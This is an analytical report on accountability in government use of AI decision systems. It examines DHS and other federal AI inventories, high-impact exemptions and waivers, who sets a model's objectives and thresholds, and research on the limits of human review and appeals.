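ELITE is one of many exemptions at DHS. The January 2026 version of the department's inventory has 238 use cases, which Hendrix divides by label:

| Label | Use cases |
|---|---|
| High-impact | 55 |
| Presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact | 49 |
| Not high-impact | 134 |

DHS exempted 49 of the 104 AI uses that it labelled or presumed high-impact. Most of the exemptions rest on the argument that the technology only supports a decision, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). DHS used this "principal basis" argument again when it downgraded a visa database in July 2026, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that law enforcement accounts for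 86 of the 238 uses, and that 35 of those are high-impact.

These figures cannot show whether 49 exemptions are too many, because a department with many minor tools in sensitive areas should have many. But since DHS published them as a separate group, readers at least know which systems to examine. If DHS had read the 2025 presumption literally, it could have put all 49 among the 134 and given no reasons.

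*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026) compares the 2024 and 2025 federal inventories. The number of flagged uses rose from 351 to 445, but their share of all uses fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. The share could have fallen because agencies applied the label less readily or because they added many office tools. To separate these explanations, Brookings matched more than 1,000 use cases by agency and name and checked whether each had kept its label.

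Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 (85%) were still labeled high-impact in 2025. Agencies had downgraded the other 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Some of the downgraded tools help FBI field offices prioritize threats. In more than half of the 32 cases, agencies said the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Another eight uses gained the label, including some in health care billing and diagnosis.

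This is good evidence against a mass relabelling of existing systems. Agencies cited the wording in at least 17 downgrades, or about 8% of the flagged uses that Brookings could match. Even those may not be due to the new memorandum, because an agency could have made the same argument under the 2024 definition, and perhaps officials just looked at the systems again.

The matching also covers only 207 of the 351 uses flagged in 2024. The rest may have ended, changed their names or disappeared from the inventory for other reasons. New tools, such as ELITE, which ICE began using in June 2025, have no earlier label to compare. The justifications are therefore more useful than the 85% figure for judging whether the new test lets such tools escape scrutiny.

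### What readers need to judge the label

Readers can judge a label only if the entry describes the system's role in enough detail for them to apply the test. Six facts would usually be enough, but DHS gives only some of them for ELITE.

| Fact | What DHS gives for ELITE |
|---|---|
| The exact output, and which functions rely on AI | Addresses added to leads; nothing on the map or the confidence score |
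| The next thing an official does with the output | Chooses actionable leads and shares them with other offices |
| Who or what selected the person or place | Nothing |
| What other evidence the official has at that point | A "full investigative process", without details |
| What happens if the official does nothing | Nothing |
| How often officials reject or correct the output | Nothing |

The most important of these is who or what selected the person or place. If ICE stated that officers use ELITE only to find an address for someone they have already decided to arrest, its case for the exemption would be much stronger, though officers could still visit the wrong home. If ICE stated that officers use the map to choose neighbourhoods, and that the map relies on the AI, the tool would be hard to distinguish from the surveillance tower, and the high-impact label would fit both.

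Agencies could describe most of this in a few sentences, as the Warm Homes entry shows. Law enforcement agencies have better reasons than an energy department to keep some details private, such as the sources of their data. But telling the public whether officers start from a name or a map would hardly help anyone avoid arrest.

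## Who sets the objectives and who approves action

Public bodies often name one person or office as responsible for an automated decision system. But several people make the choices that determine how it treats someone, and they may work for different organisations. Suppose a benefits department uses a model that scores every claim for fraud risk and flags the highest-scoring claims for investigation. The department, its supplier and all the figures in this example are fictional.

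| Role | Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the legal mandate | The department may check claims for fraud | The legislature |
| Chooses the goal | The system should recover as much money as possible | The minister |
| Sets the threshold | Any score above a certain level leads to an investigation | The supplier suggests a level and the fraud team's manager accepts it |
| Builds the system | Which data and methods to use | The supplier |
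| Authorises deployment | The system is ready for real claims | The head of digital services |
| Approves each action | Whether to stop this person's payments | A caseworker |
| Waives safeguards | The system can run without a test that the rules require | The chief AI officer |

A claimant who wants to complain needs to know which of these decisions caused the problem. The caseworker can restart a payment but not change the threshold, and the supplier can fix a fault but not change the law. The goal is easy to overlook because hardly anyone objects to reducing fraud. But if the minister had asked for correct payments instead, the supplier would have had to build a model that also finds people who receive too little.

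### What a threshold decides

Suppose the department receives 100,000 claims a year, 2,000 of them fraudulent, and the model scores each claim from 0 to 100.

| Threshold | Claims investigated | Fraudulent claims found | Honest claimants investigated | Fraudulent claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 60 | 6,000 | 1,300 | 4,700 | 700 |
| 40 | 15,000 | 1,700 | 13,300 | 300 |

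The model is the same in every row. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 catches 500 more fraudulent claims and puts 3,500 more honest people under investigation, or seven for each extra fraud caught. Lowering it again to 40 adds about 22 honest people for each extra fraud caught.

The best row depends partly on how the department values harm to honest claimants. If each fraudulent claim found saves $2,000 and each investigation costs $100, a threshold of 60 saves $2.0 million after costs, compared with $1.4 million at 80 and $1.9 million at 40. Those figures leave out the stress and delayed payments that investigations cause honest claimants. If the department values that harm at more than about $171 a person, 80 becomes the best of the three. A data scientist can calculate the $171, but whoever is responsible for benefits policy should decide whether the real harm is closer to $50 or $500.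 In this example, the supplier suggested the threshold and a manager accepted it, so perhaps nobody considered that question.

The threshold also affects how carefully caseworkers can approve each action. Ten caseworkers who each work 1,650 hours a year would have about eight hours for each case at a threshold of 80, but just over an hour at 40. Their approval could become a formality without any change to the written procedure. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports the view of one IT official at the US Department of Agriculture that staff cuts have the same effect. Agencies cite human approval as a safeguard when they argue that their systems only support decisions.

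### Keeping a record of each choice

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) proposes a way to keep track of who decided what. It borrows from English administrative law, under which courts mostly examine how a public body reached a decision rather than whether the decision was right. For example, an official whom the law names as the decision-maker can take advice but cannot hand the whole decision to someone else. A court can check this without understanding the model's mathematics, as long as the department kept a record of what the official saw and did.

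Their framework divides the work into four stages and twelve steps. The last column applies it to the fictional fraud model.

| Stage | Steps | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | The minister's reasons for the goal; the contract |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | The past cases the supplier used; the errors at each threshold |
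| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | What the caseworker saw; whether payments stopped |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | What auditors found; what the department released and to whom |

Cobbe and colleagues argue that earlier accounts of machine learning as a series of steps focused on the model and left out important parts of the process before and after it, such as procurement and audits. They distinguish managers, who decide to use a system and specify what it should do, from developers, who build it, and users, who make decisions with it. They recommend that managers document their approval of developers' important choices. In the fraud example, this would create a signed record of the threshold.

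A dispute over an American model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend shows why someone needs to be responsible for such choices. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the model had rated black defendants medium or high risk at over twice the rate of white defendants. The developers answered that the model was fair because black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both definitions of fairness are reasonable, but an imperfect model cannot satisfy both when the two groups reoffend at different rates. Someone has to choose between them, and others can challenge that choice only if they know about it.

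Cobbe and colleagues also insist on recording what people actually do, because practice often departs from the manual. For example, the fraud team's manual might require caseworkers to read the whole file, but the system's logs might show that they approve most cases within two minutes.

Cobbe and colleagues proposed the framework but did not test it on a working system. They acknowledge that too many records can make the important ones hard to find, that the records may expose sensitive information about claimants, and that good records achieve little unless someone has the power to act on them. Their three categories of people are also too broad for some purposes. "Managers" would include the minister, the head of digital services and the manager who accepted the threshold, so a useful record has to give the post of the person who made each choice.

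### When buying software sets policy

The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers can change a policy as they translate it into code, without the public procedures that normally apply to a new rule. Suppose the law treats couples who live together as one household. A programmer has to turn "live together" into something a computer can check, such as four nights a week at the same address, and that definition then applies to every claimant.

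Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger extended the argument to machine learning in *Procurement as Policy* (2019). In their view, an agency that treats a model as an ordinary purchase leaves policy choices to the supplier. They want officials to make those choices publicly and with the necessary expertise.

Officials have always used manuals and forms to fill the gaps that legislatures leave in the law, and a supplier's definition can be seen as another way of filling them. An agency that knowingly accepts such a definition can fairly be held legally responsible for it, but a supplier's code is usually harder to obtain than a manual. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who asked how an automated system calculated rental subsidies and could not find out, because another company owned the system and its intellectual property was protected.

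Another reply is that public consultation on every setting would be slow and would discourage agencies from correcting mistakes. This is a good reason to limit the procedure to choices that change who gets paid or investigated. The procedure would then cover the fraud threshold, but not the choice of server or many purchases, such as a tool for booking meeting rooms.

There is some evidence that suppliers influence what agencies buy. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies and the 44 contracts and agreements behind them. Some agencies sought an AI product, but in other cases companies offered one although the agency had no specific requirement for AI. This does not show that suppliers set policy, because an agency can take up a supplier's idea and still set its own objectives. GAO warns that its sample does not represent federal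 purchases in general.

Some agencies buy AI as a continuing service, which the supplier may update. If an update to the fraud model raised scores slightly, a threshold of 60 would flag more people even though no official had changed anything. A contract could require the supplier to give notice and retest the model before an update takes effect. But GAO found that the four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their purchases, including which contract terms on testing or data rights had worked.

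Contract terms can also set policy across many agencies. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, issued a long-awaited clause for AI contracts around the start of October 2026. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) describes relief among people who had commented on earlier drafts, as well as worries about how the clause would work in practice.

### What the inventories record

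The British form covers more of the seven roles than the American or Canadian one. As the Warm Homes entry shows, it has fields for the senior responsible owner, the supplier and human review. The UK government wants the owner to be someone accountable for the tool's use in practice, not only for its technical delivery. If several companies contributed, the department should explain what each one was responsible for. The supplier fields are among the oldest. In *Algorithmic Transparency Standard v1.1* (2021), the supplier's name and role were compulsory, but the senior responsible owner's title was not.

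Even a well-completed British entry can omit who set the system's objectives. In the government's fictional example of a council that allocates school places, the head of education is the senior responsible owner. A company called AI Tools UK built the tool and configured it with the council's policy experts. Admissions staff check the results, and a director approves them before families receive them. The model's aims, in order, are to give children their preferred schools, reduce total travel time and keep siblings together. The council also requires a score above 0.85 on a test of whether children's chances of a preferred school depend on their sex or religion. According to the entry, the rules follow the council's requirements, but it doesn't identify who ranked travel time above keeping siblings together or who chose the 0.85 threshold.

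American agencies describe the problem the AI should solve, its expected benefits and its outputs. They also state whether they bought or built the system, and name any vendor. No field in OMB's 2025 list covers who set the objective or who approves individual actions. An agency could say the fraud model addresses "high levels of benefit fraud" without revealing whether anyone had considered underpayments.

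American agencies state in their inventories whether a use case has an "authorization to operate", which is an official's permission for an information system to run. This entry does not show who authorised deployment, because agencies give the name of the system and not of the official. Vought's 2025 memorandum also treats that permission as separate from the decision to accept the risks of an AI use.

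Canada's AI Register has fields for the developer and the vendor. Das and colleagues calculated the split across its 409 systems:

| Developer | Share of systems |
|---|---|
| In-house | 43.3% |
| External vendor | 38.1% |
| Open source | 6.1% |
| Other or unspecified | 12.5% |

Microsoft is the vendor for 46 systems. That is 11% of the register, or about 30% of the externally developed systems if all 46 belong to that group. Practice varies widely between departments. National Defence reports only in-house development, while the Canada School of Public Service lists 33 outside entities.

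These figures help show how much the government depends on a few companies, but they are less useful for working out who controls a system's behaviour. A department can build a chatbot in-house on top of a company's language model, and a company can build a system to a department's exact specification. The register has no field for who wrote the specification.

### Who decides the high-impact label

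In the United States, each agency's chief AI officer maintains the agency's inventory and sets up the process for deciding which use cases are high-impact. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* counts at least 57 agencies that had appointed an officer by July 2024, as the Biden administration's memorandum directed. Vought's memorandum kept the post and gave any agency without an officer 60 days to name one.

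An official other than the chief AI officer can exempt a use case from the high-impact presumption, but the written documentation goes to the officer, who can later reverse the decision and apply the label. OMB can ask to see the documentation, and Vought requires agencies to publish a summary of each such decision, with reasons, as far as law and policy allow. According to FedScoop, some agencies described much more elaborate procedures for these decisions than others did in their 2025 compliance plans.

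Other parts of government can also influence the high-impact label. In August 2026, the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal workforce, advised agencies that tools for screening résumés or recommending candidates are generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the evidence and makes the decision (Kupor, 2026, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*). The advice does not bind agencies, which must still examine their own procedures, but OPM wanted to change their behaviour. Its chief information officer wrote that agencies too often treated every use of AI in hiring as high-impact (quoted in FedScoop, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*).

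In the same article, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that a tool for assessing and recommending candidates will probably strongly influence who gets the job. Kupor partly anticipates this objection by requiring agencies to treat a use as high-impact if officials merely ratify the AI's output or if their written reasons only restate the AI's. For recommendations about candidates, the selecting official must record an independent conclusion in the file. This is close to what Cobbe and colleagues recommend, and it would show who approved each action. However, it depends on someone checking the files, and an inventory entry has no field for the result.

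### Waivers

Agencies must follow minimum practices for systems labeled high-impact, such as testing before deployment, an impact assessment and an independent review. The chief AI officer, in coordination with other officials, can waive one or more of these practices for a particular system, but must first conclude in writing, from a risk assessment of that system, that the practice would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power and must confirm every year that the waiver is still valid. Some agencies add their own limits. The National Archives, for instance, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

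The agency must tell OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver. It must also publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, with a first deadline of 3 April 2026. If a use case is secret, the public can't learn what the system does, but OMB still requires the agency to publish how many use cases have a waiver and how many requirements it waived for each.

Agencies have rarely used this power. High-impact systems also had until the April deadline to follow the minimum practices or shut down. After that date, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with a waiver. The waiver covers the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department labels that tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed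 a waiver.

Changing the label or the stage of a project was more common. The Department of Energy relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at another laboratory as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. The Department of Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses out of deployment, which also exempted them. Some of these changes may be proper. An office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone, and the rules are meant to make agencies withdraw systems that aren't ready. But a waiver requires a risk assessment, a yearly review and a report to OMB, while removing a label requires only a written determination and a published summary. An agency that wants to avoid the minimum practices therefore has good reason to remove the label rather than seek a waiver, so the number of waivers is a poor measure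 of how many systems run without safeguards.

The chief AI officer also has a possible conflict of interest. Vought expects the officer to "champion" the agency's AI goals as well as enforce the rules. A White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, calls these officers "change agents and AI advocates". An official whose success depends on wider adoption of AI may be too willing to accept claims that a safeguard is an obstacle. But someone who knows the agency's systems well may be better at spotting a weak excuse. Larger agencies must also have a governance board, chaired by a senior leader, with members responsible for privacy and civil rights, but Vought does not require the board to approve waivers.

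The Department of Homeland Security has gone further with a revised AI directive that took effect in September 2026. It allows the department's chief AI officer to waive any requirement in the directive, including the department's own prohibitions, such as the one on improper large-scale monitoring of individuals, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, criticises the lack of an expiry date, independent review or notice to Congress and the public.

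The directive requires any waiver to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the department should still have to publish a waiver of OMB's minimum practices. Bowman's criticism is strongest for prohibitions that exist only in the directive. If the chief AI officer waived one of those, OMB's rules on publishing waivers would not clearly apply, and the public might never learn who had approved the exception.

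## How people can intervene

In the fictional benefits department, a caseworker can refuse to stop a payment, a claimant can appeal, and the minister can switch off the fraud model. These interventions solve different problems, so it helps to sort them by who acts and when. For example, if the model misreads every payslip from one employer, caseworkers could keep hundreds of claimants' payments going without anyone fixing the model.

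| Who acts | Before the decision | After the decision | On the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Reads the file and rejects the model's flag | Reopens a case after spotting a mistake | Reports a recurring fault |
| Claimant | Corrects a record or asks for a person to handle the claim | Appeals | Complains about how the model works |
| Manager | Orders a second check | Reverses a caseworker's decision | Changes the threshold or suspends the model |
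| Court or ombudsman | Rarely involved | Overturns the decision or recommends a remedy | Rules the practice unlawful or investigates it |

An ombudsman is an official who investigates complaints about public bodies. Six terms cover most of what the people in the table can do:

- *Review* means that a person examines an output or a decision and has the power to change it.
- An *override* is an official's decision to depart from the system's output.
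- In an *appeal*, the person affected asks someone with the power to change a decision to look at it again.
- *Correction* means changing a wrong fact in the data, such as an old address.
- *Opting out* means having a person handle the case without the system.
- *Suspension* stops the system for everyone, for a time or for good.

One of these interventions often fails without another. A claimant who wins an appeal may lose the payment again next month if nobody corrects the record that caused the model's error. Suspending a system has a similar limit. According to FedScoop, ICE has retired its "Hurricane Score", which it first used in 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were open. Retiring it prevents new scores but doesn't by itself help people whom officials already treated as flight risks because of old ones.

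### Green's argument

Laws on automated decisions rely heavily on officials to check each case. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world that call for such checks: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about risk assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare.

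Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions. Another fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the term precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information.

Green's argument against relying on these policies has five premises and a conclusion:

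1. Governments accept risky systems on the condition that a person oversees individual decisions.
2. This condition protects people only if the overseer can usually tell good outputs from bad ones.
3. Most of the evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
4. The condition therefore leaves much of the risk in place.
5. It still reassures lawmakers and the public, and it moves blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.
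6. Requiring human oversight can therefore legitimise a flawed system that the government should have fixed or rejected.

The third premise matters most, because the rest of the argument has little force if reviewers are good at catching errors.

### The evidence on reviewers

Psychologists have studied the problem for decades under the name *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less. It leads to errors of omission, such as when a caseworker overlooks an obvious fraud because the model did not flag it, and errors of commission, such as when a caseworker stops a payment because of a wrong flag even though a payslip in the file contradicts it. Experts are susceptible too. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, which Green cites, found that the bias persists after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

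In newer experiments, advice from a predictive algorithm can make people's predictions more accurate, but people are bad at deciding when to depart from it, rejecting good advice and following bad advice. Explanations, which several of the policies recommend, may not help. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations could make people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in the same year that people were worse at detecting and correcting a model's errors when they could see how it worked.

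Evidence from real public services is more mixed. Fussey and Murray found that police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, regularly depart from risk assessments, often to detain defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Persuading officials to override these systems more often might therefore have helped in London but done harm in American courts.

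The best counterexample comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff use a tool that estimates the risk that a child will be removed from home. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Green mentions this finding only briefly, but it deserves considerable weight because it concerns trained staff doing their own jobs. It also suggests that the third premise is a reasonable starting assumption but does not always hold.

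For the fifth premise, Green uses the case of a Black man whom Detroit police arrested because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The technology companies blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who said "what failed was a horrible investigation". The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but the chief and the companies were responsible for giving them such an inaccurate tool.

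Green finds a related problem in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that cannot change any has no purpose.

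### In defence of human review

The organisations that build and run these tools defend human review as a safeguard. Northpointe, which developed the score in the Wisconsin case, acknowledges that its algorithm makes mistakes and encourages staff to override it where appropriate. Allegheny County says that its tool has few unintended adverse effects because workers are willing to use their own judgement. Both have an interest in making these claims, although De-Arteaga and colleagues' findings give the county's claim some support.

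A better defence is that overall accuracy is sometimes the wrong measure. Suppose a fraud model flags 1,000 claims and is right about 900 of them. Caseworkers clear 100 of the flagged claims, 40 correctly and 60 incorrectly. The number of correct results falls from 900 to 880, but 40 honest people keep their payments, while 60 frauds are missed. If wrongly stopping a payment is more than one and a half times as bad as missing a fraud, the review does more good than harm, leaving aside the cost of staff. This defence applies only where officials err towards leniency, so it would not support the judges who override recommendations to release people.

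Review can also be designed better, though Green accepts that how much it could improve is an open question. One promising method is to make officials record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Another is to require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for an override. Allegheny County does this, but the method still needs evaluation. It could backfire, because it makes agreeing with the system less work than disagreeing with it.

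Green doubts that design can solve the whole problem. Agencies often buy a system because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. He also argues that perfect review would not justify a tool that is unjust even when it is accurate. Many critics see police facial recognition as such a tool. This argument applies to particular tools, though, and a government can ban those and still want good review of the others.

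His argument is weakest on appeals. He rightly says that a right to human intervention after a decision burdens people who have already been harmed, many of whom do not know about the right or cannot use it. He also expects it to improve few decisions, because people are bad at judging algorithmic outputs. But someone who appeals often brings new information, such as a payslip or proof of a change of address, and checking a payslip is much easier than guessing whether a prediction is right.

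Green would keep people involved in decisions, but he wants agencies to test whether people can oversee a system before adopting it. Agencies would run experiments first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the system. They would publish the results with their reasons for using the system, and the public or an elected body would have to approve. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments cannot use without the city council's approval. In 2022 Green found no policy that required agencies to test people and algorithms together before deployment.

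### Human review in recent enforcement

The experiments that Green cites date from 2021 or earlier, before chatbots became common in government offices. Recent disputes over American immigration enforcement provide little evidence about how well officials catch errors, but they are relevant to his claim about legitimacy. The DHS exemptions that Froude criticises rely on human review, which is close to what Green predicted. FedScoop notes that the federal test applies regardless of human oversight. This is closer to Green's view, so the weakness is in how agencies apply the test.

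The procedures for using a tool like Mobile Fortify, the face- and fingerprint-matching app, matter a great deal. In EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT Nov2025* (2025), privacy and civil rights campaigners object that ICE can treat a face match as definitive. CBP, which developed the app, does not do that. According to the letter, it and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) check federal identity documents when there is a problem with a match.

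Officers at all three agencies can presumably disagree with the software. But an officer who has to look at a passport can discover a false match, while one who can treat the match as final has little reason to look for more evidence. The letter is advocacy about ICE's policy and does not establish how often agents act on false matches. Still, the difference in procedure probably matters more to someone stopped in the street than whether an entry mentions "human review".

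### Formal and usable powers

A power to intervene is *formal* if the rules allow someone to use it, and *usable* if that person has a realistic chance of using it well. Six facts help to distinguish a usable power from one that is only formal.

| Fact | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Time per case | Reviewers have five minutes for a file that takes an hour to read |
| Information shown to the reviewer | The reviewer sees a score or a summary but not the original documents |
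| Authority and training | Staff need permission to disagree with the system but not to agree |
| Rate of overrides | Officials almost never override, or nearly always do so in one direction |
| Number and outcome of appeals | Few people appeal although many lose money, or most appeals succeed |
| Notice to the people affected | The decision letter does not mention the system |

The results of human review, such as how often officials override a system, are more persuasive than the conditions for review but easier to misread. According to European and British data protection guidance, decisions may really be automated if officials agree with a system too often. Green objects that a system that needs frequent overrides should be repaired or withdrawn. Both points are reasonable, so an override rate of 2% could come from an excellent model or from inattentive staff. To find out which, a department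 could give experienced caseworkers a random sample of cases without the system's output, then compare their decisions with the originals.

Appeal figures have the same ambiguity. If 10,000 people lose a benefit and 20 appeal, the decisions may be sound, or the letters may not explain how to appeal. A high success rate among appeals is more informative because it shows that many of the challenged decisions were wrong. It does not give the error rate for people who did not appeal, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

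Whether people are told about a system affects every intervention that relies on them. In *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector use of AI*, the British legal charity Public Law Project recommends that public authorities tell people about a system in the same message as the decision, even if the system only supported an official. The authority would also explain, without being asked, what the system contributed, and would tell people that they could ask about its accuracy, data and human oversight. At the time of the report, British rules did not require authorities to volunteer this information.

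The charity also wants notice to cover preliminary decisions. It gives the example of officials extending a couple's notice period before marriage to investigate whether the marriage is a sham. The couple may never receive a refusal they could appeal, but they still have to wait and face an investigation. If a tool selected them because of a mistake in their records, they would need to know about the tool to correct the mistake early.

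Some exceptions to notice are reasonable, because notice can warn a suspect about a criminal investigation, and people will stop reading notices if every letter mentions spell-checking software. The charity limits the second problem by focusing on decisions, and a government could delay notice in an investigation instead of withholding it entirely.

### What the inventories ask

The British and American forms cover some of these facts. The comparison below uses the fields in *Algorithmic Transparency Standard v1.1*, the British version from December 2021, and in OMB's 2025 list.

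| Fact | British form | United States federal form |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | No field | No field |
| Information shown to the reviewer | Free text | Free text on the system's outputs only |
| Decisions that people take | Free text, compulsory | No field |
| Training | Free text | Multiple choice |
| Rate of overrides | No field | No field |
| Appeals | Free text on the route, compulsory | Multiple choice on whether a process exists |
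| Number and outcome of appeals | No field | No field |
| Notice to the people affected | No field | No field |

The American form also has a multiple-choice question about whether the system has an appropriate *fail-safe*, meaning something that limits the harm if the system goes wrong. The question could be useful because a fail-safe can work before anyone notices a problem. For instance, a payment system might keep paying everyone if its fraud model breaks down. But an agency can answer yes without describing the fail-safe, so readers cannot tell whether it is a well-tested backup or only an instruction to call for help.

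Officials can answer multiple-choice questions quickly, and researchers can count the answers across thousands of entries. British free text is harder to count, and a department can fill it with vague assurances. The best form would probably combine a fixed answer with a sentence on where to send an appeal or who can stop the system. Neither existing form collects the results of review, so even a complete entry describes a formal power without showing whether people can use it.

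The entry for the Warm Homes eligibility checker listed "No formal appeal (advice only)" and referred people to the local authority. This arrangement has a serious gap, but the entry is informative because readers can see who acts next and where an eligible household might get stuck.

The entry for Mobile Fortify in an online copy of DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* is much less useful. ICE had been using the app since May 2025, but for appeals DHS chose the answer "Establishment of an appropriate appeal process is in-progress", and the fail-safe was also in progress. The answer on operator training is about developing "monitoring protocols", which does not fit the question and may be a mistake in the form or in the copy.

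These answers date from the January 2026 version, before the April deadline for putting safeguards in place, and DHS filled in most of its risk management sections in July. But even if the answer were "yes", a misidentified person would still need to know whether to ask ICE to release them, CBP to investigate the match or some other office to correct the record behind it. According to the entry, CBP owns and operates the models, and ICE only displays the results.

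Agencies can also remove answers they have already given. In July, CBP reclassified an identity app for travellers as not high-impact and deleted its risk management answers, FedScoop reported. CBP gave no reason. Any appeal process that existed before the change may well still exist, but travellers can no longer find out from the entry.

### The "Answer Engine" problem

TSA, which screens passengers at American airports, launched a tool called "Answer Engine" on 11 June 2026. In July it became the only use case that DHS raised to high-impact, according to FedScoop. DHS did not explain the new label. In the risk management section, it wrote that an appeal process was not applicable. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the label but called the appeals answer inconsistent, because the tool could contribute to a decision to detain someone or stop them from travelling.

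Answer Engine is probably a chatbot that answers officers' questions about the rules, although FedScoop describes it as a screening tool. Nextgov's *TSA is looking at using AI to improve security screening processes* (2024) reports that TSA was considering a chat engine that officers could consult about prohibited items. A few months later, Nextgov's *TSA's 'crawl, walk, run' approach to AI* (2024) quoted a TSA official who described using a language model to search the agency's policies and procedures and explain how its "3,000 policies" interact. Identity Week's *tsa embracing ai innovation lab and chatbot* mentions both Answer Engine and an internal chatbot for officers, but does not make clear whether they are the same tool.

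Suppose a TSA officer asks the tool whether a passenger can take a cooling gel for medicine through security, and the tool relies on an outdated rule and answers no. The officer could catch the mistake by opening the current policy, but nobody can remember 3,000 policies, and there is a queue. If the officer trusts the answer, the passenger loses the gel or misses the flight. An appeal decided a month later would not get the passenger onto the plane, though it might bring compensation or lead TSA to correct the tool. The most useful intervention would be a supervisor at the checkpoint who can look up the rule in the original document.

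The chatbot's high-impact label means that DHS considers its output a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects. DHS might still argue that passengers have nothing to appeal because the chatbot only answers officers, who make the decisions. OMB's wording gives this some support, since the question asks whether someone can contest "the AI system's outcome". But if the significant effects fall on passengers, they need a way to challenge the officer's decision and have someone check the chatbot's answer behind it, though not a separate appeal against the chatbot.

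"Not applicable" is a reasonable answer when a system makes no decision about a person that could be reversed. For example, the Coast Guard has since retired a high-impact tool that detected people in distress in the water. A person the camera missed could not usefully appeal. For that kind of tool, testing and a fail-safe, such as a crew member who keeps watching the sea, matter far more.

An agency should not answer "not applicable" merely because an official makes the final decision. It should say how people can challenge that decision. Nor should it give that answer merely because an appeal would come too late; it should describe what people can do on the spot. If the agency has not set up a process, it should answer "no". DHS may have a good reason for its answer on Answer Engine, but it did not publish one. If the tool cannot affect passengers in the way Bowman fears, DHS could say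 whom or what its high-impact label is meant to protect. If it can, a sentence telling passengers how to ask for a supervisor and where to complain afterwards would be more useful than "not applicable".

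## What an entry leaves unknown

"Not applicable" may be the wrong answer for Answer Engine, but readers can dispute it. They learn less from an empty field. For example, OMB's form asks for a link to a use case's privacy impact assessment "if publicly available" and "if any", so an agency can leave the field empty if it never assessed the privacy risks or if it wrote a thorough assessment and kept it private. The field would look the same if an official had overlooked the question.

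An agency may leave the assessment field empty because it never did an assessment or because it did one and didn't record it. Counting every empty field as "no assessment" will therefore accuse some agencies unfairly, but ignoring the empty fields will miss the agencies that never did one.

### Six states to record separately

Inventories and the people who study them should distinguish six states:

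| State | Meaning | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|
| No | The thing does not exist or did not happen | Ask managers or auditors whether the rules require it |
| Not applicable | The question does not fit this system | Check the reason against the question |
| Withheld | The public body knows the answer and chooses not to publish it | Make a freedom-of-information request or challenge the reason |
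| Not known to the public body | Nobody there has the answer | Ask the supplier, or press the public body to find out |
| Left blank | The field is empty, without an explanation | Ask the contact in the entry to complete it |
| Not found | A researcher searched named places without success | Search elsewhere or ask the public body |

An outsider can see that a field is blank or report that a search found nothing, but usually only the public body can say whether the answer is "no", "not applicable", "withheld" or "not known", so its form should offer those choices.

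### Mobile Fortify, answer by answer

DHS's *Mobile Fortify*, an online copy of ICE's January 2026 entry for the app, shows that the states can be hard to tell apart.

| Question | What the copy shows | Likely state |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an appeal process? | "In-progress" | No, not yet |
| Where is the open-source code? | No link | Not applicable |
| What are the potential impacts? | ICE will identify them in its impact assessment | Not known to ICE |
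| Where is the privacy impact assessment? | No link | Left blank |
| How often does the app return the wrong person? | No figure | Not found |
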